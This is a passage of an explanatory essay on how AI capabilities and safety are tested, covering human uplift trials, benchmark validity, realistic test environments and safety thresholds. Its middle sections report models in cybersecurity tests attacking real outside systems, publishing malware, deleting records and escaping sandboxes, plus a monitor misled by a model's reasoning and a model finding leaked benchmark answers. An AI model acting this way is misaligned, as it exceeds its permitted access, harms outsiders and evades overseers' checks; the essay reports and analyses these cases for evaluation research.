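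Other measures favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = .059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

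Participants' records suggest why the benefit was not larger. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice would have trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

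These results cover only the models of mid-2025 and how novices used them then, so they are not an estimate of what later models can do for a novice. Unlike the trial's participants, a novice attempting the real undertaking would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which would make it harder, but could ask other people for help, which would make it easier.

### Novices at a desk

Unlike a benchmark, the laboratory trial involves both people and physical laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) added people but not laboratory work. They gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

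Here AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts using the internet 22.2%.

But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

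One task showed no benefit from AI. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method they needed, and novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. An accidental omission from the instructions makes this result less reliable, but Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model helps less when someone has already found the key source. A trial's result therefore depends on the resources available to its control group, as well as on the model.

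Together, the two studies suggest at least two causes for the disappointing laboratory result. Novices got less help from the models than the models could provide, even on tasks done at a desk, and advice that was good enough to answer a question was not always good enough to keep cells alive.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

People who know their work well have less to learn from a model. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who maintain large, public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers, from the AI evaluation organization METR, randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's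 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Benchmarks had given reason for optimism. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without human help. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a basic web server from scratch. The METR developers worked on projects of more than a million lines that they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

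Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs, and did not find the slowdown again. AI appeared to cut the time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

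A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six jobs and seven hours on each of the other four, which is 34% of the total time. If she submits only the six, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers assign the jobs and measure the time.

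Letting developers choose their own work gave the first trial much of its realism but spoiled the second. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), its newest experiment, published on 30 November, removed that choice. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

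This is a pilot, and its single shared task is a fixed condition with all the drawbacks described earlier. It also compares two models only with each other, so it does not show how much either one helps. But it does show that a better model can make people substantially more productive on at least one demanding job.

Surveys are easier to run than trials. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But even after weeks of experience, the developers in the first trial had misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

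### Code that passes and code that people accept

In the developer trial, a job was finished when the developer was satisfied and had made any changes a reviewer asked for. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for problems reported in public software projects, and the fixes are checked by automated tests instead. Automated scoring is typical of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match with a correct one, while 13% use human ratings and 1.8% rely on them alone.

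METR (2026) measured the difference between the two standards. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The fixes covered 95 problems from three projects. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each fix. The projects had accepted all of these human fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in this review.

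METR divided by that figure to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On this scale, scores from the automated tests were about 24 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is generous to the models if maintainers sometimes accept bad work as well as rejecting good work. Let g be the share of a model's fixes that are truly acceptable, and b the chance that a maintainer accepts one that is not. If all the human fixes were good, the observed acceptance rate is 0.68g + b(1 − g), so

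g = (observed rate − b) / (0.68 − b)

If maintainers accept 34% of fixes, the estimated share of good fixes (g) is 50% if they never accept a bad one (b = 0), as METR's method assumes, but 41% if they accept one bad fix in ten. Without any adjustment, the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate differ by 35 percentage points.

Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. Others were for fixes that passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke something else. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require.

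Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers review a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests and found a valid fix for only 1 of 27 problems. This suggests that leniency was the larger problem in METR's sample, though strictness may be the larger problem in other benchmarks.

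When code passes automated tests but falls short of what people will accept, reviewers have more work to do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers' productivity rose by more than the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. A benchmark that uses only automated tests doesn't measure this review and revision.

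Current models are much better than the ones METR's maintainers reviewed, but they still usually fall short of expert standards. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Part of the rise may come from the stronger harness used in the later tests. Matching a professional may also be a stricter standard than clients would set, since many would accept slightly worse work at a fraction of the price.

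Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Those two may well meet another employer's standard, but Epoch could not have determined from their index rankings whether they met its own.

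Writing such a standard down is difficult even for the people who apply it. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, spent a day with 23 journalism practitioners designing tests for uses such as summarizing and fact-checking. The participants struggled to turn values like transparency and objectivity into something a tester could score, and people in the profession needed different things from the tests. An evaluator can use expert judges to avoid writing everything down, but must then rely on judges who reject a third of what their own projects once accepted.

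### A model alone and a person with a model

A benchmark result and a disappointing trial result can usually both be accurate, because a benchmark tests a model alone, while a trial tests a person using a model. The trial compares that pair with a person who has no model or uses a different one.

A simple formula relates the two for a question with one correct answer. Let m be the chance that the model gives the right answer, k the chance that the user keeps a right answer, and r the chance that the user finds the right answer after the model gives a wrong one. The pair's chance of success is then

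s = mk + (1 − m)r

On LAB-Bench, m was about 0.605 and s about 0.422. If novices never corrected a wrong answer, they kept 0.422/0.605, or about 70%, of the right ones. If they corrected some, they kept fewer. The formula is crude because people ask in their own words and may get different answers from the ones recorded in the benchmark. When they do, k also reflects failures to ask the right question.

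Under this formula, better models don't help everyone equally. If m rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a novice who keeps 70% of the model's right answers and rescues none of its wrong ones goes from 42% to 63% success. An expert who keeps every right answer and solves half of the tasks the model gets wrong goes from 80% to 95%. For someone who accepts every answer, k is 1 and r is 0, so the pair does exactly as well as the model.

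Delegation is becoming more common as agents take on whole tasks, and for those tasks, benchmarking a model in its harness comes closer to measuring what users get. A novice in a laboratory can't delegate the whole task, because someone still has to handle the cells. The developer trial fell in between, because developers could delegate writing the code but then had to check it against standards that the benchmark's tests did not cover. METR says that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

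Whether a test should include real users depends on the claim it is meant to support. A company can test an agent on its own to find out whether it can process invoices overnight, but it has to include its accountants to find out whether the agent helps them work faster.

### Slow trials and fast-moving models

The main objection to trials with people is that they are too slow and too small to keep up with AI. The biology trial, for example, had about 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time and still could not distinguish a doubling of success from no effect. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended, and when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old. A benchmark can test a new model within days. METR also found that a trial may become harder to run as the tools become more useful, because people refuse to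 be in the control group.

A trial with people can remain useful after the model it tested is replaced, because it can measure how well scores from tests without people predict results with them. If novices keep only 70% of a model's right answers, that finding can inform how researchers judge the next model. So can the finding that novices in a laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Researchers can then run cheap tests on every release and use the trial findings to correct the scores.

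METR (2026) tried one such test on 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. A trial with the same kind of staff and tasks could measure how much lower, and researchers could then apply that discount to new records with little extra work.

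A weakness of the reply is that the discount changes too. People learn to ask better questions, and models get better at noticing what a novice has left out, so the 70% of 2025 may be 90% by now. This is a reason to repeat trials when people change how they use AI, such as by moving from asking a chatbot to supervising an agent, but not for every new model. The trials can also be cheaper than the biology study. METR took eight hours per participant to compare two models on one fixed task. Recording every step that people complete, as Hong and colleagues did, yields far more information than counting the few who finish.

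## What realistic test environments cost and risk

Trials with people are slow, but a test in real surroundings can also affect people who haven't agreed to take part. A driving test in traffic, for example, involves other drivers. One advantage of testing British motorcyclists off-road first is that it keeps those who can't control the machine out of traffic. In 2026, several AI models being tested acted on real computer systems whose owners didn't know about the test.

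### Tests that reached outsiders

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

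All four cases came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records.

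Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The configuration error that let models reach the internet in Anthropic's four cases therefore does not explain what they did there.

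Such events are rare in any one run, but developers run these tests many thousands of times. The three cases from July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. At that rate, a developer who carried out 10,000 similar runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one incident. The estimate is crude because four of the six runs involved the same exercise and an attack on the same target.

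These tests were also more dangerous than ordinary use because the testers had removed the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They did this because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the July cases.

### Surroundings that seem both real and fake

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it judged that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. It had first taken the transcripts as evidence mainly of a faulty test, but now took the same transcripts as evidence of a faulty model as well.

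Anthropic reran the models from saved points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to take the same results as signs of a real system when they saw them without the preceding context.

Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The other, an unreleased research model, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

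Interpreting a handful of test runs took all this work. When a model attacks a real company during what its instructions describe as a simulation, the attack alone doesn't show whether the model is willing to harm people or has simply accepted the instructions. This ambiguity also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated.

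A tester can control how real an environment looks separately from whether actions in it have effects outside the test. A convincing but sealed environment gives the model reason to act as it would in real use and protects people outside the test. The four exercises had the opposite combination, because their instructions described a simulation while the environment was connected to the real internet.

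Still, these accidents revealed misconduct more severe than Anthropic's pre-release tests had led it to expect. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. This gap is a reason to build such an exercise, but not to run it on the live internet.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state limits as instructions rather than as facts. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that accepts it has a reason to treat every website it reaches as fake. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area.

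Both rules make tests safer, but they remove conditions that occur in ordinary use, where people forget to state limits and sometimes ask for the impossible. Anthropic has therefore added simulated tasks with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

### Cutting off the live web

Anthropic's August changes made offline testing the default for cybersecurity. The company had paused outside tests of unreleased models while it introduced the changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some model work over safety concerns too.

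Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

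Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

Testing offline protects website owners, who never agreed to take part. But users send agents to live websites, where pages change, logins fail and some owners forbid automated visitors. An offline test includes these difficulties only if the tester thinks to add them. The October cases illustrate the problem, because they depended on restrictions that site owners had set. Some of those cases came from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so monitoring real work can reveal what an offline test leaves out, though only after the agent has acted.

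### Why real conversations stay with the developer

Replaying old conversations does not endanger outsiders in this way, because nobody receives the new reply, but it does raise a privacy problem. People tell chatbots about illnesses, colleagues and unpublished work, and removing their names may not hide who they are.

Sheahan and Carroll point out that AI companies usually can't share these conversations with independent researchers or with one another. As a result, often only the developer can run the most realistic test of its own model, and outsiders have to trust the results.

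WildChat, the public collection described earlier, doesn't have this problem because its users agreed to have their conversations published, though they may have avoided sensitive subjects. Replaying those conversations with GPT-5.1 revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use.

Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error of the WildChat predictions rose by only about a tenth. But the error roughly tripled for one kind of misbehaviour, concealing uncertainty, perhaps because the reasoning is the only place where the model expresses the doubt it leaves out of its answer.

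Sheahan and Carroll want developers to help build newer public collections, with users' consent, and check them against private data. Developers could also give outside reviewers access to the private data. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its test transcripts for an independent investigation and allowed its employees to share confidential information, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Those transcripts record tests, however, and a similar arrangement for users' conversations would need stronger protection for the users.

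### Why a live website can't be rerun

A tester comparing this year's model with last year's wants both to face the same task, but live websites change. Their owners update prices and remove pages, and search engines reorder their results. The test can change a site too. If the first model books the last seat on a flight, the second model has a harder task.

Changes to live sites also make it difficult to investigate a surprising result. Because the transcripts preserved everything its models had seen up to that point, Anthropic could change one piece of evidence and rerun the models. An investigator who returned to the live sites would find many things changed at once and could not tell which change had affected the result.

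Testing both models in the same week removes much of the problem if the older model is still available and neither model changes the site for the other. Even then, a realistic test may stop working altogether.

### When the answers leak

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can recall them instead of working them out. An agent with web access can also find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and public code repositories. A model may come across these answers in ordinary search results, even if it doesn't set out to find the answer key, as Opus 4.6 did in the case described earlier.

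Changing websites and leaked answers can distort a comparison between models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model solves 60 of 100 web tasks in spring. By autumn, ten tasks have become impossible because pages have disappeared, and the answers to another ten have leaked. A new model that can solve 70% of the tasks without leaked answers solves 56 of the remaining 80, plus the ten leaked ones, for a score of 66. That is six points above the old model's spring score, although ability has risen by ten points. Retesting the old model in autumn gives it 48 + 10 = 58, which widens the gap to eight points. The gap is still too small because 20 of the tasks no longer distinguish between the models.

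Leaks are especially damaging to realistic tests because each task takes a long time to build. Losing two tasks removes 10% of a benchmark made of 20 long projects, but only 0.5% of one made of 400 short questions. Designers of realistic tests also like to use real problems, such as faults in public software, and the solutions may be public before the test exists.

Testers can keep tasks secret, as ARC Prize does with its official set, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good. They can also mark pages about a test with a canary string, as Anthropic did with its article about BrowseComp. This is a unique sequence of characters that lets developers exclude those pages from training data. The method fails if a developer doesn't look for the string, or if someone repeats the answers on a page without it.

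Publishing evidence about a test carries a similar risk. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could examine it. If the transcript enters the training data of later models, those models may recognize a test built to resemble the incident.

### Sealed replicas, simulated tools and recorded sites

Testers have three main substitutes for the live internet, and each loses something different.

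A sealed replica is a working copy of some websites or software, with no connection to the outside. The software runs, so the agent's actions have realistic effects, and the tester can reset everything before the next run. But a replica can include only a few of the sites an agent might visit in real use, and none of the people who run them.

A sealed test environment can also fail to contain a model, as OpenAI found when its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model try to escape before the test begins, ideally inside a second sealed environment. In recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used various configuration errors, though none had compromised anything outside the environment.

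Simulated tools, like those in Petri, let a tester imitate almost any website without building it, and nothing the agent does reaches a real system. But the invented responses may look fake.

Anthropic used this method to recreate elements of the 2026 incidents. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Another gave models coding work they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their environment.

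| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the capture-the-flag exercise, the three models whose transcripts Anthropic analysed (Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) did serious harm only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Suspicion appears to have made their behaviour worse. The exercise was a simulation, so the models were right, and the results can't settle how they would act if they recognized that a situation was real.

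Anthropic gives two more reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. The model running the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use.

The rank correlation between the table's two columns is zero, so a model's position in one scenario gave no indication of its position in the other. With only eight models, this is weak evidence about scenarios in general, but it would be unwise to rank models on a single scenario. In a third scenario, a simplified version of the attack in OpenAI's incident, none of the eight models carried out the attack, though a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The simulation could therefore detect a large difference in behaviour, even if it could not rank the released models.

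The remaining substitute is a recorded site, which saves real pages and returns them on request. The pages are authentic and identical on every run, so this is the best of the three for comparing models over time. But a recording can't process a newly submitted form or return results for a search that nobody made during recording. If each step an agent takes has a 98% chance of being in the recording, the agent will get through a five-step task without a gap about 90% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 36% of the time.

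When the new model departs from the recording, testers can fill the gaps with a simulator, much as OpenAI did for its coding tasks. But the simulator's responses are invented, and these departures are often the behaviour testers most want to observe.

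## Test conditions for safety thresholds

A forecast can be slightly wrong and still be useful. If a developer predicts 20 harmful replies per 100,000 and users get 25, the developer knew roughly what to expect. But a safety threshold turns a score into a decision, so an error of the same size may make no difference to one model and reverse the decision for another that scores near the threshold.

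Testing a model against a safety threshold requires a fixed procedure. If the threshold concerns a dangerous ability, the test also needs to give assurance about the most the model could do with skilled users. These requirements can conflict, because the harness that gets the most from one model may work poorly with another.

### Cut scores and the cost of each mistake

A cut score is the score that separates a pass from a fail. The National Research Council's *Quality Standards for Performance Assessments* (2002), part of a report on a workshop about American adult education, distinguishes two mistakes that a cut score can cause. A false positive is when a student or teaching programme gets credit for a standard it hasn't reached, and a false negative is when it is denied credit it has earned. One mistake may do more harm than the other. A state might keep paying for a programme that teaches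 people little, or close one that works well.

These terms are confusing in a safety test, where a model "passes" by scoring low. "Missed dangers" and "false alarms" are clearer. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is at least 50%, and the test's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of six points. The table shows how often a developer would act against each of two models, depending on the score that triggers action.

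| Model (illustrative) | Action at 50% | Action at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True score 50%, just dangerous | 50% | 95% |
| True score 42%, harmless | 9% | 63% |

A developer who waits for a score of 50% misses the dangerous model half the time. Acting at 40% nearly always catches it, but usually holds back the harmless model too. If the test's errors were half as large, the developer could act at 45%, still catch the dangerous model 95% of the time, and hold back the harmless one only 16% of the time.

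The right point for action depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, D the cost of a missed danger and H the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when pD is greater than (1 − p)H, which gives

p > H / (H + D)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Nobody can reliably quantify these harms, but the calculation shows why a lack of proof that a model is dangerous can be a poor reason to release it without safeguards.

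According to the National Research Council, authenticity may matter more than reliability or comparability in a classroom test that diagnoses a student's weak points. When a lot depends on the result, reliability and comparability deserve higher priority, though every test needs some of each.

This advice applies only partly to AI, because test scores can be comparable across models and still understate what every model can do. If a common harness lowers every model's score to 16 points below its best performance, it still ranks the models correctly. But a developer who compares those scores with a 50% threshold will miss every model whose best performance is at least 50% and below 66%. Students have to accept the examiner's conditions, but someone who wants to misuse a model can build a better harness.

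### Three scores for one model

Suppose a developer has promised to restrict any model that can solve 50% of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The developer tests a new model under each of the three harness policies described earlier. The numbers are invented.

| Conditions | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product harness | 35% | Will users meet this ability? |
| Common harness | 42% | Is the model more capable than the last one? |
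| Strong elicitation | 58% | Could a determined expert do this? |

The 35% score describes the performance customers would get if they used the product for such tasks. It doesn't measure how many customers will do so, which deployment simulation would have to estimate.

The developer can learn little from the score of 42% without the previous model's score in the same harness. If the previous model scored 36%, the new model is six points better. Comparing the new model's 58% with that 36% would show a gain of 22 points, most of it due to the testers' own efforts. Comparing its 35% with the same 36% would suggest that the new model was slightly worse.

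The threshold concerns what a determined expert could do, so the developer has to act on the 58% score. The lower scores don't change this, because a capable model can still fail with a poor harness. A success shows that the model has the ability, provided that the answers hadn't leaked and the result wasn't luck.

Luck can affect scores more than it may seem. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 58% has a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 68%. Reassuring scores are just as uncertain. A score of 42% on 100 tasks has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 42 + 1.645 × 4.94, or about 50.1%. That score on the common harness therefore wouldn't quite rule out a true score of 50%, even if stronger elicitation added nothing.

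A developer can keep elicited scores comparable by holding the effort constant instead of the harness. Each model could get, for example, three skilled engineers, four weeks and the same computing budget, which the engineers could use however they liked. Examiners do much the same with the Studio Art portfolio. The budget may need to rise as attackers' resources grow. When it does, the developer should retest an older model under the new budget to see how much of any increase in scores comes from the extra effort.

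### A safety margin in place of elicitation

Four weeks of skilled work on every model is expensive, and a developer may lack the time or the people. A safety margin can partly replace that work by triggering action at a lower score.

Suppose strong elicitation added 9, 12 and 16 points to the common-harness scores of three earlier models. The developer could assume the new model would gain the largest of these amounts, 16 points, and act at 34% (50 − 16) instead of 50%. The model that scored 42% would then trigger action even if nobody had tried to elicit more from it.

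The margin also causes false alarms. A model that scores 36% and would reach only 45% with the best elicitation is harmless by this standard, but the developer would still have to restrict it. The developer could then pay for full elicitation, which could show that the restriction is unnecessary. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is in the best position to reduce it.

A margin based on past gains may be too small for future ones. A margin of 16 points would have been far too small for ARC-AGI-3, where a purpose-built harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 82 points. A developer should therefore keep checking the margin by fully eliciting the capabilities of at least some models, particularly after a change in how it trains them or in the tools available to users.

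### What European developers have agreed to

The European Union has written duties of this kind into its guidance for developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the working groups behind its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), developers may show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to start on 2 August 2026.

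METR (2025) has outlined a company framework that would follow the Code, with standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test is internally valid if its result comes from what the tester thinks it comes from, and not from, say, a software fault. It is externally valid if the result also holds outside the test, and reproducible if someone who repeats the procedure gets the same result. Internal validity and reproducibility mostly call for controlled conditions, while external validity calls for realistic ones. The outline also includes safety margins, as well as trigger points for lighter and fuller tests during development and after release.

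RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help meet these three standards, both in trials with human users and in benchmarks. A developer can't meet the standards just by choosing either kind of test.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and try to minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must match the elicitation both to the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. In the worked case, this requires both the 58% and the 35% scores. A developer would also need the 42% score, or another comparable one, to see how models change over time.

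The elicitation methods named in the Code include tools, further training and adjustments to how much computing a model uses while answering. The number of attempts belongs on this list as well. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' reports on some tests of weapons-related abilities included pass@5 results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has an independent chance q of solving a task on each attempt, then

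pass@5 = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

A model that solves each task 15% of the time has a pass@5 score of 56%, so it would be far below a 50% threshold if the rule allowed one attempt and above it if the rule allowed five.

The realistic number of attempts to allow depends on how easily the user can recognize a success. Someone attacking a computer can try five programs and see at once whether any of them works. In biology, finding out which of five plans works might take months in a laboratory, so pass@5 would exaggerate how much a model helps. A threshold should therefore state the number of attempts and who picks the best one.

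According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators should get access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. These versions deliberately differ from the product, because a test of the filtered product could show only that the filters worked that day, and someone who gets around the filters will have access to the underlying model.

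### What the companies fix

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits more firmly to a description of the danger than to a particular test for it. CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy's notes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, a pool of perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and harm at least as severe as that of COVID-19.

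These details call for realistic assumptions about who would misuse the model, but they do not establish which test decides whether a threshold has been passed. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail "what evaluations will determine whether risk thresholds have been passed". It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that people may judge such arguments very differently.

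The freedom to change tests is useful because a test written two years ago may no longer distinguish between models or resemble the danger. But it also makes it harder to know whether the threshold has moved. The definition has changed at least once, in May 2026, when Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the danger better. A finding that an earlier model hadn't crossed the threshold may therefore mean something different from the same finding today.

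The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describe what a model would enable people to do. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level and during development at the Critical level.

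Both companies use a fixed year as the baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's definition refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small gains from going unnoticed. If each of ten successive models makes a team 10% more productive than the one before, no single step looks alarming, but the last model makes the team about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as productive as it was without any of them.

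The drawback is that the comparison becomes harder to make. Testers can withhold AI from a control group, as in the biology trial, but they can't give participants the internet of 2021 or make them forget what they have since learned from AI. They increasingly have to estimate how people would have managed without AI, and those estimates depend on judgement.

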